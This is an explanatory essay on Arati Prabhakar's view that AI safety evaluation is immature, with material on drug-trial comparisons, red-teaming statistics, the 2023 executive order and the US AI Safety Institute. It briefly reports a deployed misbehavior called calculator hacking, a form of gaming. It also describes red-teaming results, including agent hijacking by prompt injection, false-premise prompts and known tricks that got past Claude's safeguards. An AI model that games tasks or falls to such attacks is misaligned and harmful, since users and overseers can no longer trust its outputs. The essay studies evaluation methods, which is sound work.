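# Arati Prabhakar on the immaturity of AI safety testing and evaluation science

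## Who Arati Prabhakar is and what she has said about testing AI

Arati Prabhakar is an engineer and applied physicist who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from October 2022 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. OSTP advises the president on science and technology and coordinates research across federal agencies. She took office a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI occupied much of her first year. In 2023 and 2024 she repeatedly said that the methods for judging whether an AI system is safe and effective were at an early stage. She thought research could improve them, and that much of that research was a public responsibility.

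An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well it serves a given use. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare how different systems do on the same questions. Red-teaming is less structured: people or other programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, and record what worked. If they find few failures, the system may be robust, or the team may not have thought of the right attacks.

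Measurement science, also called metrology, is the study of how to measure something so that the results are valid, repeatable and comparable. Suppose a chatbot refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests in one company's test. A metrologist would want to know whether a second laboratory would also get 98, whether the requests resemble what people actually type, and whether counting refusals measures what people mean by "safe", since a chatbot can refuse a request and then give some of the dangerous instructions anyway. The last question is about validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure.

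### A career at NIST, DARPA and the White House

Prabhakar knew measurement from running the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and voluntary standards. *A vision for U.S. science success* (Dizikes, 2024) reports that she earned a doctorate from Caltech in 1984, directed NIST from 1993 to 1997, and directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from 2012 to 2017. She spent most of the years between the two posts at technology companies and in venture capital. DARPA funds military research that may well fail. According to Harvard Kennedy School's account of a forum held after she left office, she said that DARPA's favorite word was "risk" and NIST's was "careful."

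She had also seen machine learning at work long before chatbots, when it was still weak at language. While she was director, DARPA used it to look for patterns of cyber intrusion and to sort an Ebola survivor's antibodies for ones that might make good treatments, she recalled at a July 2024 event (Brookings Institution, *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness*, 2024).

The OSTP post carried less direct power than either agency. In *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'*, The Verge's interview for the podcast Decoder, she describes it as a staff job with about 140 people and a tiny budget. Part of the work was helping people understand what the technology can and can't do, which she called "technical ground truth" in *How does this country do big things?* (Margonelli, 2023). According to Steven Levy's 2024 interview for WIRED, she took a laptop into the Oval Office in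 March 2023 as part of this work. She and her colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware to a first grader, then to write a Supreme Court brief on it, then a song about it in the style of Bruce Springsteen. She wanted the president to take away the fairly deflationary lesson that these are computer systems that people train on data and use to make very good statistical predictions.

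### How strong her claim was

Her view of testing follows from that description, which she gave most fully in prepared remarks on 14 November 2023 at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank (Cuéllar and Prabhakar 2023, *The Future of AI Governance*). She said that a chatbot can look like a superb search engine, but the model assembles its answer from word fragments that it computes to be the most probable response. Good training data therefore helps but does not guarantee good output. Developers add guardrails, or built-in limits on what a system will produce, but users had broken many of them within days or weeks of release, in both proprietary and open-source systems.

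Prabhakar said that all hopes of governing AI depend on robust tools and methods for establishing how safe, trustworthy and effective models are, and that the AI community had made "only the barest beginning" on them. She likened the period to medicine before clinical trials. This is her strongest wording on the subject, and she presumably meant it, since she was reading from a prepared text.

She had used the drug comparison before, in an August 2023 Associated Press interview that Fortune ran as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be...* Asked how realistic it was to demand explainable AI, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had named as a priority, Prabhakar granted that deep-learning models are technically opaque. But she said most of the risks people live with come from things nobody can fully explain, and gave the example of a medicine she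 took daily without being able to predict exactly how it would interact with her cells. She did not expect "perfect measures" for AI, but she thought people could learn enough about the systems' safety and effectiveness to use them and get value from them.

That position is more hopeful than the Carnegie line suggests on its own. If a model can be safe enough to use while remaining opaque, then people have to judge its safety by testing its behavior. Bad tests are therefore a much bigger problem for her than for someone who expects to judge safety by examining a model's internal workings.

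Her written testimony to a House subcommittee that September, *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023), was milder. In it she listed the administration's published principles and its framework for managing AI risk, and added only that work was continuing on the tools and methods needed for safe and effective AI.

The following June, she was still talking about "early days". In *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar*, Hendrix (2024) read her Carnegie comparison back to her and asked where AI now stood. She answered that people were still working out how to assess a model's safety, effectiveness and trustworthiness, and then how to design models that have those qualities. She later said that NIST, which the 2023 executive order on AI had directed to develop such assessments, faced an "extremely challenging" question.

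At the Brookings Institution on 30 July 2024, Prabhakar said that making AI systems safe, effective and trustworthy was for now "a pretty empirical business", according to Brookings' uncorrected transcript. She said developers had used a great deal of data and computing power to build black boxes that do astonishing things, but the ability to trust them "does not rest on ...". She proposed publicly funded foundational research as the remedy.

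It isn't obvious how this fits with her remark about the medicine she takes every morning. In 2023 she seemed to find opacity tolerable if the tests were good, but in 2024 she listed the black box among the reasons for unease. Perhaps the first remark was about what testing could eventually achieve and the second about what anyone could rely on that summer. Her answer at Brookings didn't make clear, though, whether "foundational research" meant better ways of measuring behavior or a theory of why models behave as they do.

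Prabhakar says in these statements that methods for judging AI systems exist, that they are crude compared with what the job requires, and that improving them is hard. She does not claim that nobody can judge AI systems at all. That stronger claim was already circulating by then. TIME magazine had published Henshall's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (2024) in March, with a summary that called the tests far from ready. Her Carnegie remarks do include the words "no one knew", but they refer to what would happen to people who swallowed an untested potion.

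### Red-teaming as a start

Prabhakar's office, OSTP, backed red-teaming, one of the crude methods. It initiated a meeting on 4 May 2023 at which Vice President Kamala Harris told the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that they had to make sure their products were safe before release. Companies then made voluntary commitments that included red-teaming, and 15 had joined by the fall, as Prabhakar told Margonelli.

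The method had a public trial in August 2023, when thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make large language models (the kind behind chatbots) misbehave. The participants included community organizations and people from 16 community colleges, and OSTP contributed technical expertise to the challenge's design, according to the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023). The program lists Prabhakar on a panel there about why Congress and the White House supported the exercise (Carson and Prabhakar, *Hack the Future*).

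According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the participants had eight models and a set of challenges, such as getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET traces the term "red-teaming" to Cold War military simulations, where red stood for the enemy team and blue for the home side.

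An event like this can establish that a model will confidently produce a wrong sum when somebody pushes it in the right way. People improvising attacks at a conference can't determine how often an ordinary user would run into the same failure, or learn much about failures that nobody thought to try. Prabhakar doesn't seem to have thought otherwise. In June 2024 she told Hendrix that red-teaming and sharing best practices were a necessary start, and that deep research on how to do the work well was still to come.

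Her second reservation was about who does the testing. She told the Associated Press that the market limits how far any one company can go, however good its intentions. In Fortune's text of the interview, she called the commitments "only one part of it" and said the executive branch and Congress had to do their parts too.

### Safe enough for what?

Prabhakar's most useful point about evaluation may be that a model needs to be safe, effective and trustworthy *enough* for a specific use inside a particular system. She told Hendrix that everybody would like to know that a model has those qualities, but that in reality the answer depends on how somebody will use it. She contrasted a language model that gives medical advice with one that suggests new forms of poetry. The same model could do both, but an error rate that would be unacceptable in a clinic might be fine for writing poetry.

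This makes the tester's job clearer but also much longer. No single verdict on a model can cover every purpose, because each serious use needs its own threshold and its own evidence, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. In the interview with Hendrix, Prabhakar didn't say who should set the thresholds, or what should happen when a company releases a model before anyone knows how people will use it.

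Her emphasis on use may also explain the lack of interest she expressed that autumn in the way Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others benchmark models against human intelligence (Haddad, 2024, *Arati Prabhakar, Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*). A hospital wouldn't learn much from such a score about whether to buy the product.

She developed the point about systems on The Verge's Decoder, in an episode recorded in June 2024 and published in July. She argued that people never interact with an AI model alone, because models are always part of systems, and even a chatbot is a model plus the software around it. She then described three dimensions along which capability and risk grow together. The first is scale, meaning more data and computation, which she complained had dominated the conversation. The second is the kind of data used for training. Biological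 data, other scientific data, sensor readings and administrative records about people each bring new abilities and dangers. The third is the power to act. Once engineers build a model into a self-driving car or a missile, the action that follows from its output is what matters. Leaving out any of the three, she told The Verge, oversimplifies the conversation about capability and risk.

Prabhakar was talking there about risk in general and didn't say what it means for testing, but her point implies that a benchmark covers only part of the risk. A language model's high score on a benchmark of written questions tells a tester something about the first dimension. It tells them little about a model trained on protein data, and almost nothing about what happens when an engineer connects the language model to a bank account. To cover the third dimension, a tester has to evaluate the whole system,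 including its permissions and users, and repeat the evaluation when any of these change.

At Brookings, Prabhakar said that people discover the real risks of AI systems, and ways to reduce them, by building the systems and putting them to use. She gave the example of drug design, where the tools that help researchers target cancer cells also make biosecurity harder. People running a program who know this from the outset can build in safeguards. If she is right, some evaluation has to happen after release.

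### Harms that were already happening

Prabhakar treated fake nude images as a different kind of problem. When Hendrix asked what was next on her agenda, she said that a year earlier people had wondered which of generative AI's many risks would first cause harm on a massive scale, and that the answer had turned out to be these images, made without the consent of the real people they depict, mostly women and girls. She told The Verge it was "a today problem", and it could grow even if models became no more capable.

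Her remedies for deepfakes did not depend on better ways of measuring AI. She wanted payment companies to enforce terms of service that already ruled out such transactions, platforms and device makers to act too, and Congress to legislate on privacy and the protection of children. She also pointed out that many of the things people fear from AI are already illegal, and that the difficulty with these is enforcing the law at the new scale.

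The separation isn't complete. In her 2023 testimony, Prabhakar attributed many of the safety risks at the time to the limitations, inaccuracies and misapplication of AI systems, and cited less accurate medical diagnoses for Black people as a harm that had already occurred. A decent evaluation on the right patients before a hospital bought the system might have caught the problem. Deepfake images are different because the software does what its user wants.

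The Brookings event is the latest of these occasions on which she directly addressed the state of testing. Accounts of her later talks cover other subjects. At MIT in November 2024, Dizikes reports, she spoke about getting AI onto a path where it lets people do more and earn more. Her last public event in office, at George Washington University on 14 January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud and surveillance, according to GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025). In the excerpts that Harvard Kennedy School published from the forum after her departure, she argues that government must manage AI's harms and take an active part in using it for public ends, but she does not discuss how to measure either.

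## Does the comparison with drug trials hold?

Prabhakar's comparison with medicine implies that if doctors can learn enough from trials to use a drug without a full explanation of how it works, people should be able to learn enough from testing to use an opaque AI model. Before trials, she told the Associated Press, a seller could "hawk some powder or syrup" that might cure the buyer or kill him. She credited the improvement to clinical trials "and a process in place", which is slightly more than trials alone.

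The comparison is right about medicine, but extending it to AI needs more support. Drug trials produce knowledge because of how researchers design them, and an AI test without the same design features could produce an impressive number from which researchers learn very little.

### What a drug trial supplies

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described the stages of drug testing on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. The first trials usually test for toxicity in people without the disease. The next trials recruit patients and often compare those who get the drug with those who don't. The large randomized trials that follow are expensive and often supply the core evidence. The FDA then approves a drug for a stated disease, at a dose and by a method of administration that the trials support.

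Monitoring continues after approval, because some side effects appear only when many more people take the drug. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Reports to a US incident database helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

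Like a drug trial, an AI test can start with a fixed product, because the developer can freeze a model while testers work on it. The comparison weakens after release, when the developer may change the instructions that surround the model or replace the model within months. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI examined four ChatGPT model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Rates of misbehavior often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when the next model arrived. Updates to the models' standing instructions, which are also changes to the product, may explain some of that variation.

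AI testers have an advantage over drug researchers in setting up comparisons. They can put exactly the same question to two models, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Researchers have also run randomized trials of people working with and without AI. But a comparison is valid only if both groups are measured in the same way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which any doctor would reject. They argue that red-teaming studies often make comparisons of this kind, because "attack success rate" means different things in different studies and sometimes within a single study.

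Choosing an outcome in advance is easy in principle, and Williams and colleagues did register their hypotheses beforehand. Choosing an outcome that matters is harder. Carpenter notes that the FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size, when measuring survival would take too long. A chatbot's refusal rate is also a surrogate, since the outcome people care about is whether somebody gets hurt. Carpenter is open to surrogates but wants follow-up. AI companies are well placed to do that because they can study real conversations, which outsiders mostly can't.

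### Countless uses and hostile users

The most obvious difference from a drug is that general-purpose AI has no stated use. The contrast isn't absolute, since doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions they aren't approved to treat. But Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers often make generative AI open-ended on purpose, which leaves testers with nothing precise to measure. The same input can also produce different outputs, and a person's relationship with a chatbot can change over months in ways that a single exchange won't reveal.

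Prabhakar could have replied with her own point that a model must be safe *enough* for a particular use. Drug trials test a specific drug, not chemistry in general. If testers evaluate an AI product for a specific purpose, such as drafting discharge notes in a hospital, they can recruit the right users, choose a comparison and decide what counts as an error. Regulators already work this way with medical devices. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, says in the same Microsoft Research episode that the FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI or machine learning, and that most jurisdictions classify devices partly by intended use.

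The reply works well for the hospital but much less well for a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone. A doctor who prescribes a drug for an unapproved purpose at least has some training and the patient's history. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no prescriber or label. A developer could test the most common and most dangerous uses and monitor the rest, but each new use needs new evidence, and each update casts doubt on some of the old evidence. Existing evaluations were also far from what Prabhakar emphasized. According to Weidinger and colleagues, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

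Narrowing the use doesn't deal with people who want the system to fail, either. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, but they don't deliberately look for ways around them. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by getting them to follow an attacker's instructions instead of their user's. NIST, whose AI center helped analyze the data, reports that at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 frontier models. A trial can estimate how a drug will do in next year's patients because they will be broadly like this year's. Attackers learn, so their success rate last spring may be a poor guide to their success rate next spring.

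### Finding failures at DEF CON

The results of the August 2023 event at DEF CON show why finding failures differs from measuring safety. The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each competitor had 50 minutes for up to 21 challenges (The Irish Times' *When hackers descended to test AI* (2023)). One challenge was to get a model to invent a US law. Prabhakar spent an hour there trying the challenges and talking to students, according to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*.

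The slides list 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702, or about 42 percent (the slides give 45.39 percent). The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024), which ITPro Today republished, gives success rates by challenge. The rate was highest for faulty math, at 76 percent, followed by false geography at 61 percent. It was 45 percent for legal misinformation and only 20 percent for getting a chatbot to excuse human rights violations.

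The slides define a submission as a conversation that a participant sent in because they believed they had beaten the challenge. The 76 percent therefore means that graders accepted about three in four of the conversations in which participants thought they had made a model do bad math. These percentages don't measure how often the chatbots fail, because unsuccessful attempts were mostly left out of the count. Participants also chose which challenges to attempt, and the credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, compared with 191 for the least popular one.

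The results also could not show which model was safest. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) excerpts the organizers' later report, which explains that the data did not label outputs by company. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. The organizers describe their report as a "preliminary exploration."

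The event did work as a search for failures, though. The Washington Post reports that contestants did best when they started from a false premise. One asked about the economic impact of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the chatbot discussed Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. An ordinary user with a wrong idea could run into this problem without meaning to attack the chatbot, so developers had a good reason to look into it. Finding such problems was roughly what OSTP had wanted from the event. Alan Mislove, an assistant director there, wrote afterwards that it had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to identify new risks, but he made no claim about failure rates.

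The following year's contest came closer to testing against a stated purpose. Its organizers asked participants to report behavior outside the documented intent and scope of a single model, OLMo. *To Err is AI* (2024) records 200 such reports from 495 participants, but these still amount to a list of things to fix.

### What a clean result is worth

To illustrate with a calculation that is not Prabhakar's, suppose testers want to estimate how often a model fails rather than list its failures. They run 3,000 independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. At any higher rate, the testers would have had a more than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, so 0.1 percent is their 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

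People who study drug side effects use the same shortcut and call it the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has the event, the upper bound on its rate is 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events does not mean the treatment is free of the harm.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explains that the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean tests can't rule out 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries,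 while deployed models process billions a day. Even three million clean tests might not be enough for the largest systems, because at a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures daily.

Benchmarks are still useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to cast serious doubt on a 1 percent failure rate, and many public test sets are bigger than that. But they are too small to detect rare failures reliably, since the largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. One failure in 2,000 answers is a nuisance if it is a wrong date, but could be a catastrophe if it is a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

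A trial with 3,000 patients has the same bound, and doctors still find trials useful, so the arithmetic isn't really an objection to the analogy. AI testers also have an advantage in scale, because a company can send a model three million prompts but couldn't recruit three million patients for a trial. Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces bad behavior, instead of recording one pass or fail. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are helpful, though a tenfold error is large when the harm is grave.

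The bound also depends on the tests being independent, and test prompts often aren't, because test authors tend to write a few templates and vary the wording. Kaur gives an example with families of 25 similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family. In that case, 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper bound more than triples.

A worse problem is that the bound applies only to uses like the ones in the test. If every test prompt is a blunt request for bomb instructions, 3,000 refusals are no evidence of how the model will respond to a lonely teenager. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Those queries were ordinary traffic, not attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks,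 so nobody outside the companies can tell how well the test prompts represent them.

Williams and colleagues addressed this by replaying real conversations. They took past ChatGPT exchanges with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it. After release, they compared their forecasts with how often the same behaviors occurred in real use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a behavior called calculator hacking, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were more accurate where rates had changed substantially. The team set its threshold for detecting new kinds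 of misbehavior at about 0.003 percent, a rate that would still produce about 30 cases a day at a million daily uses.

I would not expect a drug company to predict rare side effects much better before launch. After launch, Williams and colleagues checked the forecast against real use and published the errors, which is the part of their work that most resembles medicine.

### A regulator able to refuse

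Their company chose to do that work, whereas a drug company has much less choice. Carpenter calls the FDA a "veto player" because it controls entry to the market, and he thinks that without it there would be fewer randomized trials and probably less rigorous evidence. Drugs would still have a market, in his view, but people would know less about them and have less confidence in them. He also points out that companies, not the FDA, run the trials, under rules that the government sets in detail. So AI developers testing their own models doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison. When Prabhakar made the comparison, a much larger difference was that AI had no outside body that could specify the tests and reject a product.

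If Carpenter is right, better measurement science would not be enough to give AI anything like clinical trials, because somebody would also have to make companies use it. Prabhakar's phrase "a process in place" could include such a requirement, and she did say that government had to do its part, but in the hopeful version of her analogy, most of the credit goes to the testing.

However, a regulator can't sensibly demand a test that nobody knows how to run, and a veto based on poor tests would block good products and let bad ones through. Carpenter himself worries that a regulator who thinks only about what can go wrong will delay or block some useful drugs. Minssen adds that prescriptive rules can discourage the gradual improvements that AI-based tools depend on.

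The history of car safety suggests that tests and institutions can develop together. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the industry first blamed drivers and responded with education and licenses. When deaths kept rising, attention moved to seat belts and to how well a car protects the people inside it, and European rules later added pedestrians and cyclists. Nobody had a finished definition of a safe car in 1966, when Congress passed the law that led to a national testing agency. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation needs shared institutions and much more money. Running one broad set of benchmarks, Stanford's HELM, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free.

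## How the view entered federal policy, and what became of it

The federal government's first step toward shared institutions for testing AI was to ask companies for voluntary commitments. According to Politico's *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023), the chief executives who met Vice President Harris in May 2023 had a month to suggest rules. The office of Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff, worked with the companies on a document they could accept, and Biden announced the commitments on 21 July. By then Amazon, Inflection and Meta had joined the original four companies, as Prabhakar told Margonelli.

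The companies promised internal and external red-teaming of their models for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security. But the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied promises about particular models only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore keep its red-teaming promise without running any new tests on chatbots already in wide use. The promises were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

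Some critics thought the commitments were toothless, while officials told Politico that the commitments were what was possible in a month. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in a July commentary for CNAS (2023) that there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities, so it was good that the commitments emphasized testing by third parties. His view is close to Prabhakar's, and he published it some weeks before she compared AI to medicine in her Associated Press interview.

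### What the 2023 executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Its first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, which requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". "Repeatable" and "standardized" are words metrologists use. The same paragraph calls for monitoring after release, which drug regulators also rely on.

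The order then gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to turn the principle into methods. NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming, start an initiative on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help make testing environments available. The Department of Energy had the same deadline for a plan to develop its own evaluation tools, which had to be able to assess systems somewhat stronger than existing ones.

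The Commerce Department had a much shorter deadline for imposing the one duty that fell on companies. Within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, it had to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report on their training plans, security and red-teaming results. These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

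Applying this definition requires measuring a model's dangerous capabilities, and NIST was only about to start working out how to do that. The drafters therefore used the amount of computation instead. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, and the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days.

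Computation is easy to count but only a rough proxy for danger. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, which is at least consistent with Prabhakar's later point to The Verge that the kind of training data matters as well as the scale.

### Collecting results before the tests were ready

For the six months between the two deadlines, companies would have to give the government test results before NIST had finished its guidance on testing. The order provided for this gap. Until the guidance existed, a company had to hand over the results of any red-teaming it had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help with bioweapons had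 no result to send.

A critic could fairly object that officials were demanding results before anyone knew how to interpret them. Suppose two companies each report that their red team got no useful bioweapons advice out of a model. One hired ten virologists for three months, and the other had two engineers spend an afternoon on it. The reports look alike, and without a common method an official can't use them to compare the models. The official might even be worse off than with no report, since a clean result could be falsely reassuring.

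The best reply is that a test that finds a danger is easier to interpret than one that finds none. If a red team gets a working recipe for a pathogen out of a model, officials should want to know, even if the method was haphazard. NIST also needed to see what companies were testing before it could write sensible guidance for them, and the companies would keep releasing models in the meantime. A misread report would also do limited damage, because the reporting requirement gave Commerce no power to block a release.

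This seems right for about the first six months. After that, the design works only if the guidance arrives and the reports start to follow it.

### How much of this was Prabhakar's doing?

TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) suggests that the order might not have happened if Prabhakar hadn't demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden in the Oval Office. Her own account is more modest. She told Levy, in the WIRED interview, that Biden already knew about AI and that the main thing that changed in that period was his "sense of urgency". She told TIME that he went straight to asking how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were.

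The demonstration came seven months before the order, and Biden heard about AI from many other people in between. Prabhakar co-chaired his council of science advisers, which discussed the subject with him in early April. When asked then whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be," according to Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023). *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes two cabinet discussions, meetings with executives and civil society groups, and fake images of Biden and his dog. It also reports that he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain, which Reed said gave him plenty more to worry about. Its account of how the order came about does not mention Prabhakar.

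It does quote Reed, and the evidence for his role is stronger. Politico reports that Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, put Reed in charge of developing the administration's AI strategy, and that he led the creation of the order. He chaired an AI meeting scheduled three times a week, which Prabhakar regularly attended. The order also made whoever held his post the chair of a new White House AI Council, on which the OSTP director was one of 28 named members. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* also credits him with leading the work on both the commitments and the order, but it is an employer's announcement of a new hire and so not a neutral source.

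In the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Reed gave some of the credit for the order to Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, calling her "a driving force" behind it.

His worries also differed from Prabhakar's. He told Politico that voice cloning kept him up at night, and that every company should take responsibility for whether its products are safe. That view doesn't require an opinion about whether the tests are good enough. Prabhakar's distinctive concern was that a company might take the responsibility seriously and still not know how to determine whether its products are safe.

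Her part in the order is only partly documented. OSTP initiated the meeting that led to the commitments, and in the fall of 2023 she told Margonelli that "we're working on an executive order for the president's signature". She also told Levy that the order was so bulky because "we" had deliberately covered a broad set of risks. Biden gave her office substantial work in the order, including the lead on a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. But the passages on NIST's tests and the companies' reports assign OSTP no role. That is only weak evidence about who wrote them, since drafters would naturally assign measurement work to NIST.

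The record shows that Prabhakar helped get the president's attention and took part in drafting the order, but it doesn't show that the testing provisions came from her. They closely match what she said at Carnegie, but she said it 15 days after Biden signed the order, when explaining the administration's policy was part of her job. Withers and others already held the same view. A draft of the order or a colleague's recollection could show whether the provisions came from her. Without one, the evidence establishes only that they match her stated views.

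### The US AI Safety Institute

In June 2024 Prabhakar told Hendrix that the president had used the order to instruct NIST to start an AI safety institute. That is slightly wrong, because the order's text doesn't mention such an institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it separately a few days later, during an international AI safety summit in Britain, and said it was acting "at the direction of President Biden". Husch Blackwell's *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency* dates that direction to two days after the order.

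She was right about who gave the instruction, and the institute's job was to support the work the order assigned to Commerce. The slip matters only because the order did not last. An institute announced separately and housed inside NIST was probably easier for the next administration to keep.

The institute's mandate was close to what Prabhakar had been asking for. It was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them, and provide environments in which researchers could study new risks. Kelly became its first director in early 2024. Prabhakar called her "a great choice", and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the institute would develop the measurement science needed for safe AI. Within a year of the order, the Department of Commerce had also set up a consortium of about 280 members to work on AI safety.

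This work had very little money. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in its March 2024 spending law. Prabhakar told Hendrix that Kelly was "off to a great start" but that the institute would need much more. Federal research as a whole had just taken a significant cut, which she blamed on budget caps from Republicans in Congress. She said that China had announced a 10 percent increase in research spending the same week. She didn't say how much money the institute needed or which tests it should develop first.

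Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST announced on 29 August 2024, at least gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings in November and December. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and the models' ability to develop software and AI.

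The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards. The American team tried publicly known tricks for getting around them, and most of the time these worked. A result like this is useful even when the science is immature, because nobody needs an agreed measure of robustness to learn that well-known attacks get through.

### Revocation and a new name

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when NIST's guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models was still a draft. Under the provisional arrangement, companies had spent a year reporting whatever tests they happened to run, and officials never reached the stage at which reports would follow a common method. The objection that the results could not be interpreted had a good answer in 2023, but that answer depended on work the government did not finish.

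A few days later Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order. According to the Federal Register (2025), one of the three officials who had to carry it out was the president's assistant for science and technology, a title Prabhakar had held alongside her post at OSTP.

The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, though the center kept much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with companies and evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security.

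Michael Kratsios, Prabhakar's successor at OSTP, justified the change that July by arguing that NIST should work on measurement standards for AI and should not do safety evaluation. Despite their party difference, he and Prabhakar both think that measuring AI well is an unsolved scientific problem, that the federal government should work on it, and that NIST is the right place for that work.

Prabhakar's own reasoning gives Kratsios some support. If a model only has to be safe enough for a particular use, a standards agency has no special authority to decide what is enough. It could supply the methods and let hospitals, banks and regulators set their own thresholds. NIST had worked in roughly this way for decades before it was asked to evaluate chatbots.

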